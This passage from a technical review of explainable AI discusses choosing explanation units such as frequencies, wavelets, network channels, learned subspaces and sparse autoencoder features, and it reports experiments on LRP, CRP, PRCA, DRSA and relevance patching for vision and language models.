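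One experiment used a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, whose signal also picks up arm movements. Deleting the most relevant 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the most relevant 3% of time points. Deleting random frequencies changed it by only 9, so the larger effect was not simply due to deleting frequencies instead of time points. In one recording with an accurate estimate, the relevance was concentrated on the heart rate and its second harmonic. In another, where the estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, it was concentrated on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

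For a seizure detector, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates a brain recording from many electrodes into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07, compared with 0.44 when they kept only a random source. They also split the input of a forecasting model into a trend and a seasonal pattern. In a long-range forecast, the trend's contribution was off by 21% and the seasonal pattern's by 5%, which showed that the model handled the trend badly.

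*One Wave To Explain Them All* reports that on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, switching from pixels to wavelets raised Integrated Gradients' insertion score from 0.113 to 0.447 (higher is better) and lowered its deletion score from 0.113 to 0.049 (lower is better). On environmental sounds, wavelets also improved insertion, from 0.267 to 0.436, but made deletion much worse, from 0.047 to 0.260. Adding up the attribution scores at each scale showed that networks trained to resist adversarial examples relied more on coarse structure than ordinary networks did. Earlier research had found the same, but had to filter the pictures repeatedly.

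### Choosing a unit

Brüsch and colleagues note that no existing method can identify the right units for a given model. One suggestion is to use whichever units give the sparsest explanation. *Explanation Space* (2024) offers several candidate units, including differences between consecutive values, and finds that frequencies give a simpler explanation than time points for recordings of engine noise.

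However, a sparse explanation is not always faithful. When Kechris and colleagues compared four transforms on spoken digits, wavelets had by far the lowest complexity (1.30) but the worst deletion score (0.254). The complex cepstrum, which is based on the logarithm of the spectrum, had a complexity of 4.22 and the best deletion score (0.097). When the task was recognising the speaker's sex, time-frequency units had the best deletion score.

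Another option is to show several units side by side. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, trained networks on signals containing a short distinctive shape, a dominant frequency or both. In an example with both, the time map highlighted the shape and the frequency map highlighted the dominant frequency, so either map alone would have missed one of them. Tran, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *MIX*, go further and use the scores from one wavelet view to refine those from another.

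Rezaei and colleagues also propose a test for when both maps are necessary. It uses the uncertainty principle, by which a signal and its Fourier transform cannot both be highly concentrated. If $N_t$ time points and $N_f$ frequencies are not zero, then

$$N_t N_f \ge N$$

They argue that two maps that break this bound must show different features. But the bound applies to a signal and its transform, and relevance is the signal multiplied by the network's response. Suppose a model uses only the first value of a constant signal. One time point gets all the relevance in the time map and the mean gets all of it in the frequency map, so the product is 1, which breaks the bound even though the model used only one number. Their own results point to the same problem. With two of their networks, 78% to 100% of the signals containing only one of the two features had LIME maps that broke a version of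 the bound that tolerates small values.

*CENDRe* applies the change of unit to concepts a network has learned, instead of to its output. It groups similar internal activations into concepts and measures how strongly an input matches one concept compared with the others. The gradient of that match, passed through a virtual layer, shows where the concept lies in time, frequency or both.

In one test, a network had to distinguish signals with extra energy at 70–75 Hz from signals with extra energy at 170–175 Hz. Mapping the relevance of its two concepts over time showed no pattern. The Fourier map placed the first concept in the correct band but spread the second across a wide range of frequencies. The short-time Fourier map located the second at 170–175 Hz and showed that it was active only at isolated moments. Wavelets showed the same timing, but their highest band covered 100–200 Hz, which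 was too wide to identify the frequency.

Frequencies were the wrong unit for sensor readings from a chip factory. One concept responded to the abrupt steps at the start of the process. It appeared at those steps in the time map, but in the frequency map it covered the whole spectrum almost evenly. A reader with only the frequency map could have mistaken a few abrupt steps for a broad mixture of frequencies.

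## Can the units be taken from inside the network?

Segments and atoms learned from pictures do not depend on the classifier, so a user can compare two models in the same units, but neither model necessarily relies on them. Units can also come from a model's activations, the values its neurons take on real inputs. These units can follow the model's computation more closely, but they differ from model to model, and a person has to work out what each one means.

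### The circularity objection

Apicella and colleagues chose units that do not depend on the model. In their paper on autoencoders, they warn that deriving concepts from the classifier can create a "short-circuit", because the explanation then uses concepts closely tied to the classifier.

Units taken from inside the network can make an explanation uninformative, which is easiest to see near the output. Suppose one direction in the last hidden layer amounts to "looks like a dog". Giving this direction all the relevance for the class "dog" is accurate but tells the reader almost nothing. A method that searches for units with high relevance also has a statistical problem. The units it finds have high relevance by construction, so their scores are weak evidence that they matter. Testing the units on new pictures and checking what happens when the input changes can address the statistical problem.

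With independent units, the opposite risk is that the model may largely ignore them. Chormai and colleagues warn that some concept methods, which analyse activations without taking into account how the model responds to them, may extract directions to which the model is mostly invariant. The warning applies at least as much to atoms learned from pictures. LRP gives an ignored atom a score near zero, so the reader won't mistake it for evidence. A more serious problem is that the dictionary may lack an atom for something the model uses, which then ends up in the residual.

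A close tie between the units and the model is mostly an advantage when we want to know what the model relied on. It matters more that the units are independent of the model when we are checking the model against an established vocabulary, such as the regions of a brain atlas.

### One heat map per channel

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the picture, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) use channels as the units. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), runs LRP from the class score down to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of all channels except the chosen ones to zero, and then continues down to the pixels:

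$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_j\, R_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Repeating the pass for each channel gives one heat map per channel.

In the small network from the first section, hidden neurons A and B have relevances of 6 and 4. Here, each neuron stands for a channel.

| Relevance passing through | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
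|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The third input looks irrelevant in the ordinary map, but the separate maps show that it counts against the class through A and in favour of it through B.

Summing a channel's heat map gives the channel's relevance for the whole prediction, and summing over one region gives its relevance there. Achtibat and colleagues use superpixels as the regions and label each one with its most relevant channel. The resulting "concept atlas" shows where the evidence is and uses the channel labels to indicate what kind it is.

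To find out what a channel detects, researchers usually look at the pictures that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the pictures in which the channel has the most relevance, a procedure they call Relevance Maximization. The difference matters because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, four channels all seemed to detect buttons or keys and responded to similar parts of the same pictures. Two, which represented round buttons, counted for "remote control" and against "laptop". A third, which represented keyboard layouts, did the reverse.

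For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary LRP map highlighted the bird's head. The channel maps linked the head to a red spot and a black eye, but the most relevant channel responded to the dots on the bird's body.

A person still has to name such concepts by interpreting example pictures. One channel helped a network recognise safes by responding to the thin white lettering of a watermark. The same channel responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so "watermark" would be a misleading name, and deleting the channel could make the network worse at recognising other classes.

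### Could users detect a shortcut?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested their explanations on people. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture as a cue. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations of pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. The study covered five explanation methods, each with its own group of 25 participants.

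| Method | Correctly detected the border's influence | Correctly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Participants were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the other methods, including ordinary LRP maps. That comparison makes the study more informative about LRP than the user studies of segments, which did not include an LRP pixel map. However, participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident despite doing no better than chance.

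The CRP group saw example pictures as well as heat maps, so the study does not separate the effect of the channels from that of the examples. The paper also states that the researchers chose the group size so that the differences would become significant. If they chose it after seeing some of the results, the reported significance is overstated. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

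### From channels to directions

A network may spread one concept over several channels or use one channel for several concepts. Chormai and colleagues therefore allow a unit to be any direction in activation space, or a subspace spanned by several directions. Each unit is one block $U_k$ of the rotating virtual layer described earlier, with relevance $R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$ for activations $a$ and context vector $c$. Applying the rotation and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged because $\sum_k U_k U_k^\top = I$. A single channel is the special case in which $U_k$ is a single column selecting one of the original axes.

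LRP can then continue from each subspace to the pixels, which gives a joint pixel-concept explanation. Its entry $R_{pk}$ is the relevance that pixel $p$ contributes through concept $k$. When conservation holds at both steps,

$$\sum_p R_{pk} = R_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{p,k} R_{pk} = f(x)$$

Under some further assumptions, the concepts' maps also add up to the ordinary pixel map, $\sum_k R_{pk} = R_p$, as in the table for A and B. In a larger example, Chormai and colleagues split the VGG16 network's evidence for "basketball" into four maps, which appeared to show the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

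### Finding the most relevant direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find important directions in data. Its uncentred version picks the direction $u$ with the largest average value of $(u^\top a)^2$ over the activations $a$. This average depends only on the activations, so PCA can pick a direction that doesn't affect the model's output.

For example, suppose two pictures have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ in a layer with two neurons, and the context vector is $(0, 1)$ for both. The output depends only on the second neuron, and each picture has a total relevance of 1. PCA picks the first neuron because its average squared activation is 9, compared with 1 for the second, but the first neuron has zero relevance in both pictures.

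Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), one of two methods that Chormai and colleagues propose, maximises average relevance instead. For a subspace with orthonormal columns $U$, the average relevance is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\bigr] = \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(U^\top\, \mathbb{E}[a c^\top]\, U\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(U^\top \Sigma\, U\bigr)$$

$$\text{with} \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$$

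The last step in the first line holds because transposing a matrix does not change its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Since $\Sigma$ is symmetric, the best $d$-dimensional subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues, so no iterative search is needed. Each eigenvector's average relevance is half its eigenvalue. In the example, $\Sigma$ has a single non-zero entry, a 2 for the second neuron, so PRCA selects that neuron, with a relevance of 1. If the context vector always equals the activations, PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA.

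A PRCA component can have more relevance than the whole layer. Suppose every picture has activations $(1, 2)$ and context vector $(2, 1)$. Each neuron has a relevance of 2, for a total of 4. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 9 and −1. The first component weights both neurons equally and has a relevance of 4.5, which leaves −0.5 for the remaining direction. The rotation has created a unit that counts against the class, although neither neuron does. A negative remainder after PRCA may therefore come from the choice of axes.

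### Splitting the evidence into several subspaces

The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole activation space into $K$ subspaces that are meant to capture different parts of the model's strategy. It uses only the positive part of each subspace's relevance, $R_{k,n}^+ = \max(0, R_{k,n})$ for data point $n$, and combines these values in two steps:

$$S_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_n \bigl(R_{k,n}^+\bigr)^2} \qquad\qquad \max_{U^\top U = I} \; \Bigl(\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \sqrt{S_k}\Bigr)^2$$

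The first step favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some data points over those that are moderately relevant to all. Relevances of 4 and 0 give $S_k = 2.83$, while relevances of 2 and 2 give $S_k = 2$. The second step favours an even division of relevance between subspaces, since otherwise one subspace could take nearly all of it. Two subspaces with $S_k = 4$ give an objective of 4, while two with $S_k$ values of 8 and 0 give an objective of 2.

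This problem has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates two operations. It takes a gradient step that increases the objective, which usually leaves the columns slightly out of square, and then restores their right angles and unit lengths with

$$U \leftarrow U (U^\top U)^{-1/2}$$

The objective can have several local maxima, so different starting matrices may lead to different subspaces.

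### Patch-flipping results

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods on 50 ImageNet classes. For each class, they collected activation and context vectors at 20 random positions in each of 500 training pictures. They evaluated the resulting subspaces on separate pictures by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels, starting with the most relevant, and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the class output as patches are removed, so lower is better. They also ran the test on a ResNet18 trained to recognise places.

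The next table gives the scores when the heat map includes only the relevance that passes through one direction.

| Direction | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| No projection (whole layer) | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

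PRCA found the best single direction in every column. On NFNet-F0, the most modern network, PCA did worse than a random direction, which is consistent with the concern that PCA can pick directions the model doesn't use.

With LRP on VGG16, one PRCA direction did better than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection removes inhibitory signals that otherwise hide mildly relevant features. LRP on a second version of VGG16 gave the same result, but the scores were close (4.91 against 4.98). In the other cases, the whole layer did slightly better.

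To test DRSA, the researchers split the layer into four subspaces and made a heat map for each. At each step, they removed the next patches on all four maps at the same time. The activation-only version in the table uses the DRSA objective but replaces the context vector with the activations.

| Partition | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
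| None | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Activation-only | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

With LRP on VGG16, DRSA lowered the score by 3.16 compared with no partition. A random partition alone lowered it by 1.90, or 60% of the total. Learning the partition from the activations lowered it by another 0.87, and taking the model's response into account lowered it by a further 0.39. The random partition accounted for 85% of the improvement with Shapley values, but only 20% on NFNet-F0.

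The score measures the output against the share of patches already removed, so removing more patches per step does not by itself explain the random partition's success. One possible reason is that even a random split can separate positive evidence from the negative evidence that cancels it. Another is that using four maps spreads the removals over the picture, while removals based on a single map may begin with several neighbouring patches of the same object. A fair estimate of DRSA's contribution should therefore use the random partition as its baseline.

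On NFNet-F0, DRSA and its activation-only version tied at 1.96. This is compatible with PCA's poor result on the same network because the PCA test kept only one direction, and a bad choice of direction can discard most of the relevant information. Four subspaces that together fill the layer discard nothing, and LRP still uses the model's response to score them. Beyond that, the response matters only for deciding how to group the directions. DRSA's lead over the activation-only version was also small compared with the uncertainty in some other cases, such as ResNet18, where the lead was 0.24 with error bars of up to 0.40.

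The test gives higher scores to concepts that appear in different places. If a network used both the colour and the shape of a bird's beak, two subspaces could separate these concepts perfectly and still highlight the same patches. The results support the claim that DRSA finds evidence in different places, which is narrower than the claim that it finds different concepts.

### A watermark as a unit

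VGG16 partly relies on watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. When Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to this class, one of the four subspaces responded strongly to the watermark. The relevance of that subspace distinguished pictures in which the network used the watermark from other pictures with an AUROC of 0.909, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SpRAy, which clusters whole heat maps, reached 0.842.

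They then added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points without retraining. Retraining the last layer on pictures with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points.

This example strongly supports taking units from inside the network. A segmentation algorithm would probably divide the faint characters among several segments, and a dictionary learned from pictures might leave them in the residual. DRSA isolated them because the classifier responded to them. Nobody had to label the watermarks in advance, although a person still had to recognise that the subspace represented an illegitimate cue.

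However, SpRAy may be a weak baseline. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups of exceptions. Their study compares several methods for correcting shortcuts, but not DRSA, so it does not replicate the watermark result.

### Recent uses and tests

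*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of PRCA, uses the method to train a small network to imitate a large one on a few classes, such as types of truck. PRCA selects the part of each layer in the large network that the small one should copy. The new version of PRCA maximises the margin between the top two classes and adds two terms that reward large activations and a large model response, to make the result more stable.

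The full method usually beat other ways of training the small network, but PRCA contributed little to this. Replacing it with PCA lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on five tasks and raised it by 2 points on the sixth. Leaving out the step that centres the small network's activations lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 13.2 points. PRCA's large advantage over PCA for a single direction therefore does not appear in this task. One likely reason is that a subspace with many dimensions can include the relevant directions even if the method does not select for relevance.

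*LLEXICORP* (2025) interprets CRP's channels, heat maps and example pictures for end users. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) describes an extension of CRP, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, that summarises a model's behaviour over a whole dataset as a set of prototypes.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* extends the idea to neurons in several layers. Their joint relevance is the sum of the relevance on all paths through the network that pass through all the chosen layers' neurons. To test this for two sets of neurons, the researchers removed each set separately and then both together:

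$$C = f(x) - f_{\setminus 1}(x) - f_{\setminus 2}(x) + f_{\setminus 1,2}(x)$$

If the two sets affect the output independently, $C$ is zero. For channels in VGG16, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with $C$, compared with almost zero for the sum of the separate LRP scores. The size of this gap is unsurprising because the sum was not designed to measure interactions. For clusters of channels, the gap was much smaller, with correlations of 0.40 for joint relevance and 0.33 for the sum.

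An accurate relevance score does not show whether a unit detects a valid cue. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated DNA sequences. The network used 16 units, but only eight detected patterns that affected the true outcome. The eight units with the highest CRP relevance included only about half of the valid ones, because the network relied just as much on the units that detected shortcuts.

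The proposed remedy is a statistical test of whether a unit's relevance carries information about the true outcome beyond that of the other units in its layer. It tests groups of similar units before individual ones and limits the chance of any false discovery. In the basic simulation, it found nearly all the valid units once the dataset had at least 2,000 sequences, half used to form the groups and half to test them. In a real network that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA, it selected 112 of 352 units, and many of the patterns they detected matched known binding sites for proteins that regulate genes.

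## What happens when the units are sparse autoencoder features?

The orthogonal subspaces of Chormai and colleagues cannot outnumber the neurons in a layer, but a network may use many more concepts than it has neurons, with only a few active for any one input. Researchers who study language models therefore often take their units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary with many more atoms than the layer has neurons.

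### A dictionary for activations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of weights, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each weight $f_k$ by a fixed direction $v_k$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_E(x - b) + b_E\bigr) \qquad\qquad x = \sum_k f_k(x)\, v_k + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The directions $v_k$, which are the columns of the decoder, are the dictionary atoms. Researchers call an atom together with its weight a feature. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$ serves as the residual. Training makes the error small while penalising the sum of the weights. Some SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest weights and sets the others to zero.

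In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many atoms as the activation vector had entries, and the reconstruction errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

The encoder computes a code in one step, without solving an optimisation problem for each input. But an overcomplete dictionary allows many codes for the same activation, as in the four-pixel example, so the relevance scores depend on the encoder as well as on the atoms.

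### Feature scores and the error node

Suppose LRP has run from the output down to the layer with the SAE, so that the context vector $c$ is known there. The formula for picture atoms then applies unchanged:

$$R_k = f_k\,(v_k \cdot c) \qquad R_\varepsilon = \varepsilon \cdot c \qquad R_b = b \cdot c$$

These scores add up to $x \cdot c$, the relevance of the whole layer. Marks and colleagues give the same identities for gradients and treat the error as an additional unit, which they call the error node.

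In the small network from the first section, neurons A and B have activations of 3 and 4, and their context vector is (2, 1). The table shows an SAE with three features and no constant.

| | Direction | Weight | Model's response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Feature 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error node | (0.1, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

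As with a picture dictionary, the error can account for a larger share of the score (10%) than of the activation vector's squared length (2.6%).

The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error has to stay constant during the backward pass, like the stored residual in Apicella and colleagues' method. Marks and colleagues hold it constant when they compute feature gradients.

### Relevance patching

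Studies of language models often compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parent" and "The parents". Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and records how the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly but requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output.

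Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. They call the method relevance patching. If a component has the activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, its score is

$$s = (a' - a) \cdot c$$

The coefficient is the context vector. If $a'$ is zero, the score is the component's ordinary relevance with the sign reversed. Like attribution patching, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

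Comparing two inputs also lets a unit that is absent from one of them get a nonzero score, whereas ordinary atom scores are always zero for absent units. Suppose the second prompt lowers the weight of feature 2 from 4 to 1 and raises that of feature 3 from 0 to 2. Feature 2 then scores −6, and feature 3 scores +2 even though the first prompt did not activate it. Similarly, comparing a 4 with a 9 could give a score to the stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9.

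### Rules for transformers

Relevance patching needs a propagation rule for each kind of operation in a transformer. Most of these rules hold part of the operation constant during the backward pass.

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
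| Gate (product of two signals) | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | Use LRP-0, LRP-ε or LRP-γ |

Normalisation shows why plain gradients are a problem. For example, an operation might divide two inputs, 3 and 4, by the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5, and output the first result, 0.6. Scaling both inputs equally leaves the output unchanged, so the Gradient × Input scores, 0.384 and −0.384, must sum to zero. Holding the length constant gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output, but it leaves out the second input's influence through the length. Setting that input to zero would raise the output to 1.

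Gradient × Input overcounts relevance at gates. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2, each factor gets a score of 6, so the scores total 12 although the output is 6. Halving the gradient, known as the half rule, corrects this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the half rule conserves relevance through the gated layers of modern language models if the activation factor is held constant.

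In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for linear layers, applied the half rule only to the models with gates, and used no special rule for attention.

### Agreement with real interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The table shows how well each approximation correlates with the measured effects for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

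| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

The residual stream is the vector that each block of a transformer reads and adds to, and is unrelated to a decoder's residual. An MLP is the fully connected part of a block. Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, all except attention in GPT-2 Small. Relevance patching's correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect agreement on GPT-2 may not extend to larger models.

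These results are for whole model components, with scores summed over their dimensions, so they do not show that the scores of individual SAE features are equally accurate. The advantage over gradients also depends on the test. Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching on a benchmark that measures how well methods find the attention heads and MLPs behind a behaviour in Llama 3.1. Relevance patching and a plain gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

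### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse feature circuit is a small set of SAE features and error nodes, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of a model. To find one, Marks and colleagues scored every node and kept those above a threshold, then did the same for the connections. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete".

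To test a circuit $C$, they set all nodes outside it to their average values and measure how much of the preference $m$ for one verb form over the other remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the model without the circuit should score 0.

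Marks and colleagues computed the node scores with Integrated Gradients in ten steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment with relevance patching and the same SAEs, using 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Both groups found that about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Relevance patching was about as faithful as Integrated Gradients and didn't need the extra steps. It did somewhat better for neurons and for feature circuits without the attention and MLP error nodes.

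The circuits that people interpret may explain much less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they covered about a fifth of the behaviour. The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause gives a plausible account of a mechanism, in which features detect the number of the subject, recognise the start of the clause and promote the matching verb form.

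Raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons. They gave the 30 most influential features for this task an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, while the most influential neurons averaged 30. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might find the features harder to understand.

Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier that sorted biographies by profession. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining only the last step raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data from the start. Removing the features changed the model's behaviour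 as intended, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

### The cost of leaving out the error

Both groups also removed the error nodes from their circuits. The model's performance collapsed without the residual stream error nodes, but removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

This was hard to predict from Marks and colleagues' tests of individual SAEs. The residual-stream SAEs captured 85% to 96% of the variance, and replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction preserved 92% to 97% of that layer's contribution to predicting the next word. The circuit test removes the errors from many layers at once, so small losses can accumulate, and later layers receive activations unlike those they normally process.

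A ranked list of features that omits the error nodes therefore may not explain the model's actual prediction. The error's relevance should appear next to the feature scores, just as the residual's relevance should appear next to the atom scores for a picture dictionary. A small score does not mean the error is safe to delete, because deleting it can have effects that a linear score misses.

Including the error also complicates the comparison with neurons. An error node is a whole vector, so counting it as one unit makes a feature circuit look smaller than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons are not comparable, so they also report results without error nodes.

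### Are neurons worse units?

Arora and colleagues found that the large gap between features and neurons depended partly on which neurons the earlier studies counted. Those studies used each MLP's outputs, after a final layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. With relevance patching instead of Integrated Gradients, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement.

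This removes most of the size advantage that SAE features seemed to have, although the original result was for a different and much smaller model. Relevance patching helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and need no additional training, but they are still hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions.

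LRP can also score the connections between units. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses relevance propagation to score connections between transcoder features. Transcoders learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

### Features in a vision model

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on CLIP's final image representation, allowing 64 active features per image. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the match score. This method is attribution patching rather than LRP, with the second activation set to zero and the sign reversed.

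The match score is a cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of the picture's vector. The scores of all the features, the constant and the error therefore sum to about zero, as in the normalisation example above, if the bias in CLIP's last normalisation is negligible. Each feature's score estimates how removing that feature would change the match score, but the scores are not shares of the match score.

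Dreyer and colleagues tested activation times gradient against Logit Lens, a common method that compares a feature's direction with the text and ignores how active the feature is. When they deleted features in order of importance, activation times gradient scored 16.8, Logit Lens 20.0 and a random order about 25, where lower is better. Activation times gradient also revealed hundreds of features that CLIP used unexpectedly, many of them linked to words with several meanings or to writing in the picture. It also showed that a classifier for skin lesions relied on the background, which the researchers then corrected.

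Researchers often name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, but attention moves information between patches, so the evidence for the feature may be in other patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used AttnLRP to trace features of a CLIP model back to the patches that caused them. They started from one feature's activation and propagated relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer layers below it, so the result explains the feature's activation rather than the model's output.

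One feature, which Han and colleagues called "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Relevance propagation traced this activity to spilled pills, and the feature depended on both the pills and a frowning face. The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer and looked for those that were active in a different part of the image from what caused the activity. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14% of those inspected. These counts depend on the researchers' own judgement.

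Another experiment inserted patches into a blank picture and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches ranked by AttnLRP restored it faster than patches ranked by where the feature was active. AttnLRP also outperformed Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. This supports using LRP to find what activates a feature, but the experiment didn't measure how important the feature is to a prediction.

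### Would another training run give the same features?

Nelson and colleagues found that two dictionaries for the same vision network could have similar atoms but use different atoms for the same input. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries on a larger scale by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

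On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred almost every time or almost never. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the field less favourably, stating that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. It recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, though, they spanned similar subspaces in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divided the same region in different ways. The group's total relevance may therefore be more reproducible than the scores of its members, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not test relevance scores.

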